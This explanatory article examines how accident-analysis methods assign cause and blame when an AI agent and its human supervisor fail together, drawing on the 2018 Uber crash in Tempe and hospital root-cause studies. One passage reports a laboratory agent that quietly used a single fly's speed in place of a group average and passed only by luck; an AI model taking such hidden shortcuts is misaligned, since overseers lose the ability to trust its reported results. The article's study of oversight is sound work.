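# How accident-analysis methods assign causes when an AI agent and its human supervisor fail together

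## Why is it hard to say what caused a failure that an AI and its supervisor share?

Accident analysis is the study of how a harmful event came about, usually to prevent a repeat. Investigators developed its methods in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and now have to apply them to AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that takes a goal from a person, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan with tools such as a web browser, a payment system or a database. Organisations that use agents commonly assign a human supervisor to watch, approve or correct what the agent does. When a supervised agent does damage, the supervisor is often the last human, meaning the person whose action or failure to act most closely preceded the harm.

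An invented case shows the difficulty. A company's AI agent reads supplier invoices and prepares the payments, and a clerk must approve each payment before any money moves. The agent misses a decimal point and prepares a payment of $480,000 instead of $4,800. The approval window shows the supplier's name and the invoice number but not the amount. The clerk handles three hundred payments a day, the number her manager has set, and she approves this one. The supplier is insolvent, and the company does not get the money back.

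### Cause, blame and remedy

Investigators looking into the lost money might ask what caused the loss, who is to blame for it, or what the company should change. People often confuse these questions, but the answers can differ. A cause is something that made a difference to the outcome. Blame depends on what others could fairly expect of a person, given what she knew and could do. The choice of remedy depends on which change would work and what it would cost. The clerk's click helped cause the loss, but few people would blame her much for it once they had seen the window. The cheapest remedy is probably to add one more line of text to that window, though the designer who left it out may have broken no rule.

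Ordinary talk about "the cause" obscures the difference between causing a harm and being responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the legal theorist Wex Malone's 1956 work on how people pick one cause out of many. He found that only practical interests guided the choice, and concluded that calling something the cause of a harm was just another way of assigning responsibility. One can accept his observation without accepting this sceptical conclusion. Some legal economists go further in separating cause from responsibility. They would place liability on whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost, even if someone else caused it.

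### Three ways of sharing control

What a supervisor could have done about a failure depends on the supervisor's job, and the usual phrase, "human in the loop", covers several jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several, from setting the agent's goal to investigating an incident afterwards, and notes that the person sees different information in each. Three arrangements are common.

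In one arrangement, the supervisor approves every step, or every important one. The clerk does this, as does a traveller whose browser agent finds a train, fills in the passenger's details and asks permission before paying. OpenAI presented ChatGPT's agent mode this way in 2025, telling users "you're always in control". *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats that line as typical of how companies describe oversight. The usefulness of an approval depends on what the request contains and when it arrives. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a user who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. If the agent has already done something irreversible before asking, the user can no longer prevent it.

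In another arrangement, the supervisor watches the agent and intervenes when needed. For example, an office worker might tell an agent to reorganise a shared folder, then watch a log of its actions, ready to stop it. Some evidence suggests that this is rare, although many people picture supervision this way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents for professional work. Most of them seldom watched an agent as it ran. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took too long, and one found it better to stop an agent and start again than to redirect it mid-task. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, so the result may not hold for other workplaces or for the longer tasks that agents now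 take on. The developers also tended to hand over small pieces of work, which gave them less reason to watch.

The last arrangement is auditing afterwards. For example, a developer gives a coding agent a bug to fix in the evening and reads the changed code the next morning. The developers in the interviews talked about this form of oversight more than any other. Some read every line when the code was going into a larger product but let the agent run freely on a prototype. A reviewer who reads only the result can miss mistakes in how the agent reached it. In a biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent that had to average the walking speeds of a group of flies used the speed of a single fly instead. By luck, its answer fell within the permitted error, and only a review of the steps exposed the shortcut. Such reviews are long. In another of Passi and Singh's examples,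 five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. An audit also comes too late to stop an email or a payment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that, for irreversible actions with unacceptable remaining risks, review after the fact is insufficient on its own and people need a way to step in beforehand.

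One person may do all three jobs in an afternoon, and may also have set the agent up. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a kind of oversight that people exercise before and after the agent acts, and hardly at all while it acts. With this kind of oversight, the last human involved before the harm could be someone who wrote an instruction hours earlier and had since left.

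### The but-for test and the last human

Anglo-American law usually tests for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without it, which is called the but-for test. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction for US federal juries, *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined*, describes the test as a way to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Its example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Each failure may count as a but-for cause, and neither has to be the main one.

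The clerk's click is a cause by this test, because the money would have stayed where it was if she had refused the transfer. This tells us very little about her, because the company created her post so that someone could stop a bad payment. Anyone in a post like that, careful or careless, counts as a cause whenever a bad payment they could have stopped goes through.

But so do many others. There would have been no loss if the agent had read the decimal point. If the designer had put the amount in the window, the clerk would very likely have noticed a figure a hundred times too large. If the manager had set the daily number at fifty, the clerk might have had time to open the invoice. And if the directors had never bought the agent, there would have been nothing to approve. James Reason, the psychologist behind the Swiss cheese model of accidents, found this pattern in large disasters. In *The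 contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), he wrote that they came from many factors, "each one necessary but singly insufficient" to bring about the catastrophe.

The but-for test can also miss causes. Suppose the reject button had broken that morning, so that the agent would have paid no matter what the clerk clicked. Her approval is then no longer a but-for cause, since the money would have gone anyway. The broken button isn't one either, since she would not have pressed it. Because the test changes one factor at a time, it identifies neither as a cause, and an inquiry that relied on it alone would leave a useless safeguard in place. Legal theorists have proposed repairs to the test. Under one, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm.

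When a failure has many causes, people single out some of them. Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law* draws on experimental psychology to support an older theory that common sense favours abnormal events and human choices as causes. The agent's misreading was abnormal, and the clerk's click was both a choice and a lapse. The layout of the window is easier to overlook because it had been the same for months, and people rarely think of a familiar screen as an event.

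The last human involved may get less of the blame in law than common sense would assign. A later human act can "break the chain" between an earlier person's conduct and the harm, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists strict conditions for this. The later act has to be gravely culpable, which usually means intentional and sometimes reckless. Negligence is not enough, so a supervisor's inattention would not ordinarily relieve the designer or the manager of responsibility. People are usually not liable for merely failing to prevent a harm unless they have undertaken to prevent it, as someone whose job is to watch a machine can fairly be said to have done.

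### Hindsight and the stop rule

Everyone who investigates the payment knows how it ended, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable once one knows that it happened. Training in weighing evidence does not remove this bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, who found it in judges' assessments of negligence. An investigator looking at one transfer sees a glaring error, but the clerk saw three hundred windows that looked alike, nearly all of them correct, and people check less when a machine is usually right. Hindsight also makes the designer's omission look more obvious, although an investigator has to go further back to find it.

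Investigators also have to choose how far back to go. Every cause has causes of its own, and the but-for test gives no reason to stop at the clerk, the manager or the directors. In the abstract of *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that finding the causes of an accident after the event depends on a pragmatic stop rule. The rule may be written down or just a habit. An insurer can stop at the first party who has to pay. A safety team may stop at the first thing it has the power to fix, and a team with no power over the software will tend to find that the clerk needs training. If the same team went back one more step, it would reach the window. When the stop rule is unstated, readers can therefore mistake judgements about blame and remedy for findings about cause.

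### A yardstick for oversight

An analyst who does go further back should look for oversight design flaws. These are features of the arrangement, such as a lack of information, time, authority or training, that would make most people in the supervisor's place fail. Passi and Singh list four conditions that supervision needs in order to work, and each can easily be turned into a question about the clerk.

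- Knowledge: the supervisor understands what the agent can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail. Did anyone tell the clerk that the agent sometimes misreads decimal points?
- Observation: the supervisor can see and interpret what the agent produces and the steps it takes on the way. Was the amount anywhere in view?
- Control: the supervisor can direct the agent's work, for instance by limiting its tools or forbidding certain actions. Could she have set a ceiling on payments?
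- Timely intervention: the supervisor can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the agent before errors build up. How long did she have, and could she recall a transfer?

Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button does not help a supervisor who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Passi and Singh report that the builders of the agents they observed put most effort into intervention, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is often easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. If they are right, a common flaw in 2026 is that supervisors can intervene but have too little information to do so effectively.

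Their list is based on narrow evidence, mainly from one computational biology laboratory and earlier interviews and research, and words like "adequate" and "meaningful" leave the analyst to decide how much is enough. Still, the list is not unusual, since *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) covers much of the same material in two categories, monitoring (what the supervisor is aware of) and intervention (what the supervisor can change).

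The four conditions can be used to test accident-analysis methods. A method will reveal a flaw in the design of oversight if its steps require the analyst to ask about each condition. A good analyst can ask about the approval window with any method, or with none, but a hurried one who already thinks the clerk was careless will ask only if the method requires it. If the answers show that the clerk knew of the fault, saw the amount, had the authority to refuse and had plenty of time, an explanation that rests mainly on her becomes much more plausible.

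### The moral crumple zone

A supervisor can be blamed even when those conditions are missing. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that prescribed or gave guidance on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. He found that most of the research suggested people could not reliably do what the policies required, and he argued that the policies allowed vendors and agencies to shift accountability to lower-level staff.

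*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The article opens with the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian.

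The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 is one of Elish's main cases. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument directly showed the operators the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions "led to the accident and exacerbated its severity", and they would count as a cause under the but-for test. But she objects that the public story left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

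### Models and methods

Where an analyst stops looking for causes depends partly on their accident model, a theory of how accidents happen in general. An accident-analysis method is a procedure for investigating a particular accident, and it usually rests on such a model, whether or not its users are aware of it. If the model assumes that an accident begins when some part breaks, the analyst will look for a broken part, and a clerk who missed an error fits that description. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) follow the engineer Nancy Leveson in holding that accidents can happen when no component has failed. For example, the approval window may have displayed exactly what its specification required.

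Four families of methods are widely used. In root-cause analysis, investigators work backwards from the harm, asking why at each step, until they reach a cause that the organisation can remove. The Swiss cheese family, based on Reason's work, represents an organisation's defences as slices with holes. Its best-known method, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), sorts the failures behind an accident into levels, from the operator's act up to senior management. Rasmussen's AcciMap places the contributory factors on one diagram, from government at the top to equipment and surroundings at the bottom, with lines showing which influenced which. Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats an accident as a failure to control a system. Analysts use its methods, CAST after an accident and STPA before one, to examine who or what controls the system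 and on what information.

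## What happened in the 2018 Tempe crash, and what did the official inquiry blame?

Researchers have compared these methods most directly on one accident, the crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel. Published analyses have applied fault trees, HFACS, AcciMap and CAST to the crash, and new ones still appear. Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, used a hybrid of the Swiss cheese model and the Management Oversight and Risk Tree. The crash is a historical test case and doesn't show how automated cars behave now, because the car ran experimental software that Uber had changed in important ways by the end of 2018.

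The fullest account is the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019, HAR-19/03) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's sensor data and cabin video.

### The last six seconds

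The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Vasquez's job was to watch the road and the automated system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and she had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

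| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg; classified as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified as "other" (an unknown object), standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Reclassified as a vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Still a vehicle, now predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
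| 3.8 to 2.7 | Classification switched several times between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified as a bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Still a bicycle, predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassified as "other", partly in the car's lane; system planned to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassified as a bicycle, fully in the car's path; one-second hold on braking began | Looking down |
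| About 1 | Hold continued | Looked back at the road |
| 0.2 | Hold ended; alert sounded and a gradual slowdown began | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when Vasquez took the wheel, at 39 mph | Began to steer left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object as she walked steadily across the road. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Even with a correct label, the software might not have predicted her path, because it did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

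Uber had built in the braking delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. The system then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over, but it did not alert the driver when the delay began. After that second, the car braked if it could still avoid the crash within those limits; otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to lessen the impact of a crash it could not avoid.

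Vasquez therefore had 0.2 seconds of warning. Nineteen minutes earlier, she had taken control three seconds after a different alert signaled that the system was disengaging.

### Where Vasquez was looking

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. One look, on the same stretch of road a lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

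Her streaming account played a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). The cabin video shows her putting a phone in the console before the drive, but the camera could not see the phone after that. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

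### Uber's design decisions

The Volvo's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfectly working sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance, though a British test-track reconstruction also found that the standard car would have avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

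In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Before then, one operator watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Vasquez had begun her training in the second role. After the change, the driver did both tasks, recording events on a tablet mounted on the centre stack. Uber told investigators that the tablet had made recording simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more cars. But the driver now had to look away from the road at least occasionally, and had nobody beside her to spot a hazard or notice if she was using a phone.

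Every test car had a camera facing the driver, but nobody monitored it live and managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, dismissing nine and retraining the rest. It usually checked only after someone had reported a possible violation, so this figure says little about how common the practice was. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 1*, repeats a report from *Wired* that an Uber supervisor had asked for the second operator back a few days before the crash, because cars with one occupant often returned damaged. (He is an expert witness, and not the Green who surveyed oversight policies.)

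### The probable cause

Congress requires the NTSB to determine the "probable causes" of the accidents it investigates. Its statement on Tempe has three tiers:

1. **Probable cause:** "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system's operation, "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone".
2. **Contributing to the crash:** the Uber division's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", its "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators", and its "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency". The NTSB called all three a consequence of the division's "inadequate safety culture".
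3. **Further contributing factors:** "the impaired pedestrian's crossing of N. Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk", and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

The but-for test cannot explain this ranking. The crash would probably have been avoided if Vasquez had been watching the road, if Volvo's braking had been on, or if Herzberg had waited. The NTSB's report does not explain why one factor is the cause and the others only contribute. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, traces the distinction to a tradition in transport safety that treats the proximate cause as the probable one and more remote causes as contributing factors. He points out that closeness in time does not fully explain the Tempe ranking either, since Herzberg and the software were also acting in the final seconds.

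The NTSB made 19 findings, which cover the software's failure to recognise Herzberg, the limits on emergency braking, the disabled Volvo systems and the removal of the second operator. None of these appears by name in the probable-cause statement, which mentions the operator's phone but not the one-second hold on braking.

The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame, and the law bars its reports from civil suits for damages. People outside the agency easily miss the distinction between finding a cause and assigning blame. Newsday's report on Vasquez's sentencing described the NTSB's finding as the "main cause" of the crash.

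### What happened in law

The criminal case against Uber ended before the NTSB had finished its work. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had worked with the company, so the Yavapai County Attorney took the case to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 she found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and returned the matter to Maricopa County (Yavapai County Attorney, 2019). According to Fortune (2019), she also recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further, and Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

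Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as David Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, which made a crash "not a question of if but when".

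### Does the finding contradict the analysis?

The lawyer could have cited the NTSB's own analysis in support. Investigators described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and wrote that research consistently shows people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. They found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or developed effective countermeasures, and that its safety culture had helped create the conditions for her distraction. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt opened the meeting on the probable cause by calling the actions of both the driver and the automated system "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes him as calling the collision "the last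 link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

Green argues that the probable-cause finding contradicts all this. He reasons that if 72 uneventful laps of the same route would dull anyone's attention, then Vasquez's inattention resulted from the job Uber had designed, and the NTSB had no good reason to stop tracing causes at her. He would instead ask who had the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the death, and his answer is Uber and Herzberg. His test resembles the rule legal economists use to assign liability. It is a reasonable basis for choosing a remedy, but it does not show that Vasquez's inattention made no difference.

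Green also argues that very few people supervising such a car would have avoided Herzberg even with their eyes on the road, because she wore dark clothes, came from the side and appeared where nobody expected a pedestrian. If he is right, the operator's looking away was not even a but-for cause of the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The lower figure assumes that the driver saw her only after leaving a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. It also seems cautious, because it appears to subtract the car's full 2.1-second stopping time, although a car braking to a halt covers only about half the distance it would at a steady speed.

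The visibility evidence is weaker. A police officer driving the car towards the site at 5 mph could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, but the officer knew to expect a pedestrian, and a driver at 45 mph has no such warning. Green calls the sight-distance test "logically misguided" in *Death By Uber Part 2*. But Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training had included motorised dummies that simulated them, so it is hard to accept that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk was so unexpected. I would give more weight to the NTSB's estimate than to Green's claim, but the estimate is for an alert driver, and the NTSB's report explains why a person in Vasquez's job was unlikely to stay alert.

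The best defence of the finding is that the operator streamed a show on a phone for the whole drive, against a company rule. Complacency can explain why someone's attention drifts, but this looks more like a choice. The NTSB called the 26.5-second look a clear example of "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Defenders of the finding can also point out that all six of the NTSB's recommendations went to organisations: two to the federal road-safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. NACTO, which represents city transport officials, praised the agency in *NTSB Finds Inadequate Safeguards in Place for Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Across U.S* for focusing on "systemic causes".

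The NTSB's finding is defensible if it means only that Vasquez's inattention made a difference. It is much weaker as a ranking of causes, because the NTSB gave no reason for placing her distraction above the decisions that made it likely and left the car without a backup.

### Vasquez and the conditions of oversight

By Passi and Singh's four conditions, Vasquez was better placed than the clerk with the approval window. She had the relevant knowledge, since she had completed at least three weeks of training and the NTSB ruled out poor understanding of the system as a factor. She could observe the road clearly, but the tablet showed only the route and the car's movement, so she could not have seen that the system kept changing its classification of Herzberg. She could take control at any moment by steering or braking, though Uber had set the system's operating limits. She had time to intervene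 if she was watching the road, but almost none if she waited for the alert.

These conditions leave out whether a person can keep watching. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a different set: causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Their example of lost self-control is close to Vasquez's job. Oversight of a fleet of autonomous vehicles becomes ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. On their account, someone who lacks self-control in this sense is not morally responsible for the failure, but someone is responsible if they have power, knowledge and self-control and do not care to do the job.

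Much of the dispute over Vasquez is about whether she lacked self-control or lacked fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues accept that the two can be hard to separate, since when a long run without trouble makes people careless, their carelessness can be described as either. Knowing how other drivers behaved when they were alone on the same route would help in judging whether the job had an oversight design flaw. Uber's cameras had been pointed at them for months, but the NTSB published detailed gaze figures only for Vasquez.

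## Does root-cause analysis stop at the supervisor?

The NTSB traced Vasquez's inattention to Uber's safety culture, but still named the inattention as the probable cause. Anyone doing a root-cause analysis must also decide where to stop when working backwards from a harm, usually with less time and fewer staff than the NTSB. Most US hospitals carry out these analyses after serious incidents, and researchers have studied the practice more in healthcare than in any other field.

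In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) describe the method as a range of tools, many of them borrowed from engineering and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and procedures). They object to the name because it suggests that an accident has one root cause, or only a few.

### From timeline to corrective action

*Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, a study of long-term care, divides root-cause analysis into four steps: collecting data, charting the causal factors, identifying the root causes and recommending changes.

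Root-cause charting usually starts with a timeline. The timeline of the Tempe crash in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) begins at 21:14, when Vasquez drove the car out of Uber's garage. Uber had decided to remove the second operator months earlier, so the timeline doesn't include that decision.

Investigators may then sort possible causes on a fishbone diagram. The harm goes at the head, and bones for categories such as people, equipment, procedures and surroundings branch off the spine. For Tempe, the operator's phone use would go on the people bone, Volvo's disabled automatic emergency braking on the equipment bone, and the decision to have operators work alone on the procedures bone. The categories encourage analysts to consider several kinds of cause. But the diagram does not show how the causes affect one another, such as how working alone made it easier for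 the operator to use a phone unnoticed.

The five whys technique arranges causes in a chain. Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, recommended asking "why" five times about any problem to make its nature and solution clear. A fault tree also works backwards, but it branches. Whichever tools they use, investigators finish by choosing corrective actions, such as a new training course or a change to the equipment.

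### Two chains from the same facts

The five whys can give very different results for the Tempe crash, even when an analyst starts from the same facts.

| | Phone chain | Job-design chain |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the car kill Herzberg? | It hit her at 39 mph. | Vasquez did not brake in time. |
| Why? | Vasquez did not brake until after the impact. | She was looking at a phone. |
| Why? | She looked back at the road only about a second before it. | She was alone, on a route she had driven many times without trouble. |
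| Why? | She had been looking down towards the centre console. | Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. |
| Why? | She was looking at a phone. | Uber wanted to run more cars and had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency. |

The two chains are consistent on the facts, and both include the phone. The phone chain takes five small steps to reach it, while the job-design chain reaches it in two, which leaves three questions about Uber. An analyst would probably recommend a stricter phone rule after writing the phone chain and a second operator after writing the job-design chain, but the procedure has no rule for choosing between them.

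In *The problem with '5 whys'*, Card (2016) found the same weakness in a hospital case in which a patient received someone else's medicine. One chain runs from an unchecked wristband to a broken wristband printer, a label jam and the printer's poor design. If the analyst skips the questions about the check and the jam, the chain ends instead at the hospital's belief that "non-clinical" equipment does not affect safety. A third chain starts with two patients with similar names in one room and ends at a culture of "just get the job done". Card compared these chains with a tree diagram of the same incident with more than 75 causes and contributing factors. An analyst using the five whys would identify one or two of them, less than 3 per cent.

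The first question matters as much as the size of the steps. Someone who asked why the car had not braked, rather than why Vasquez had not, would reach the one-second hold on braking and the disabled Volvo system without mentioning her.

The chain that goes furthest back is not always the best, because, as Card points out, the most distant cause is often a poor place to intervene. In his example, a device that prevented staff from giving medicine without scanning the wristband would do more than a better printer. At Tempe, Volvo's emergency braking was close to the crash in the chain of causes, and it would probably have prevented the death whatever Vasquez was doing.

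### Where the search stops

Rasmussen's account of stop rules predicts that many investigators would stop at the phone. In his account, a search back through causes ends when the evidence runs out, when the search reaches something abnormal but familiar that people accept as an explanation, or when it reaches something the investigator knows how to fix.

Vasquez's phone use meets all three conditions for stopping the analysis. Cabin video and streaming records showed what she did almost second by second, but no instrument recorded why her attention went where it did. Rasmussen thought it was generally hard to continue a causal trail "through" a person. Distracted driving is also a familiar explanation for a crash. And Uber already had a cure, since it had been dismissing or retraining operators who broke its phone rule.

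Which causes seem familiar and which cures are available depend on the investigator's job, so Rasmussen expected a manager, a designer and a judge to stop tracing causes at different points. A designer of driver-monitoring systems might well stop at the cabin camera that nobody was watching. The job-design chain also has a stop rule and ends at Uber, though an investigator could go on to ask why Arizona let the company test its cars with so little supervision.

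Peerally and colleagues describe something similar in hospitals, where teams may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience" and leave out causes they think their organisation cannot fix. They also note that hospitals don't directly control their equipment suppliers, so responsibility can end up back with the hospital. A company that rents its AI agent from an outside developer is in much the same position, since it can retrain its clerk but usually not the model.

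### The fault tree of the crash

A fault tree puts the accident at the top and the events that produced it underneath, joined by logical gates. An AND gate means every event below it had to happen, and an OR gate means any one of them was enough. The analyst can work out the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that would produce the accident. For example, if an accident needs A together with either B or C, its minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {A, C}.

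Stanton's fault tree of the Tempe crash has three branches under an AND gate:

- **The pedestrian crossed in an inappropriate place.** She was under the influence of drugs, the paved central reservation looked like a crossing, the sign was small and unlit, and the paving was on her way to a homeless shelter.
- **The emergency braking did not activate.** Uber's engineers had switched off Volvo's system.
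- **The driver intervened too late.** She was watching a show, her job included monitoring a display in the centre console, and the car gave no warning. Below the show are three further events: eight-hour shifts, being alone in the vehicle, and complacency about the automation.

Stanton groups fault trees with methods that tend to search for faulty components and emphasise human error. His own tree nevertheless traces causes past Vasquez to the design of her job, so the technique does not have to stop at the supervisor. However, he is an experienced human-factors researcher, and a less experienced analyst could have applied a stop rule at the show by making it a basic event, which is one the analyst decides not to break down further.

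The tree leaves out the management decisions behind its basic events. It includes "Alone in vehicle" but not the decision to remove the second operator, the unwatched cabin cameras, or Arizona's light regulation. It also omits the software's trouble classifying Herzberg, which Stanton includes in other diagrams of the crash. The one-second hold on braking is missing too. Stanton was working from the NTSB's preliminary report, months before the final one came out.

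Stanton used only AND gates in his fault tree because he was describing an event that had happened. His ten basic events therefore form a single minimal cut set, which implies that removing any one of them would have prevented the crash. Like the but-for test, this gives no reason to rank one cause above another. The claim is also stronger than the evidence supports, since nobody has shown that Vasquez would have put the phone away if her shift had been shorter.

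OR gates would help more in judging the design of oversight, because they show the other ways a supervisor could have failed. A driver may miss a hazard because she is looking at a phone, recording an event on the tablet or daydreaming. Suppose, with invented figures, that these affect her 10, 5 and 20 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least one is affecting her at a given moment is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80), or about 32 per cent. A perfectly effective phone ban would only reduce this to 24 per cent. A tree of one night's events would leave out the tablet and the daydreaming, because only the phone mattered that night.

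### What hospitals recommend

If root-cause analyses often stop at the person nearest the harm, their recommendations should mostly aim to change what people do. Three studies have counted these recommendations. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined eight years of analyses at a teaching hospital in New York State. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) covered the public health system of Victoria, Australia. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) sampled investigations from three Australian states, and 39 per cent of those investigations used root-cause analysis or its revised form, RCA2.

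| Study | Sample | Training, reminders and similar | Design changes and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg and colleagues | 302 analyses from 2001–2008; 106 proposed solutions, 499 in all | 42% (training 20%, reinforcing a policy 15%, counselling 7%) | 9% (physical surroundings 5%, IT 5%) |
| Hibbert and colleagues | 227 analyses from 2010–2015; 1,137 recommendations | 48% "weak" | 8% "strong" |
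| Bowditch and colleagues | 300 investigations from 2022–2023; 1,006 recommendations | 43% "weak" | 6% "strong" |

The Australian studies used a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which rates recommendations as weaker the more they depend on people changing their behaviour. Training, for example, is weak. Most of the remaining recommendations were rated "medium", a category that includes reviewing an existing policy. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, reviewed earlier research and likewise judged less than 7 per cent of recommendations to be strong or directed at the system.

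One of the New York analyses ended this way after surgeons left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators decided that the hospital's counting policy was "effective as written", attributed the event partly to human error, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings. The hospital recorded 25 cases of objects left inside patients over the eight years. Its procedure also required each team to choose one final verdict, and the options allowed a team to attribute substandard care to "systems" or to an "individual practitioner", but not to both.

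Recommendations are only indirect evidence about causes, because a team might find a fault in the system and still propose training as the cheapest response. Bowditch and colleagues also counted the causes, classing 47 per cent of the contributing factors as personal and 19 per cent as organisational. Of the 300 investigations, 32 identified only personal factors. But the personal category is broad and includes teamwork and the patient's own condition. Factors to do with individual staff, such as their decisions, made up 17 per cent. In nearly all the reports, investigators said they took a systems approach.

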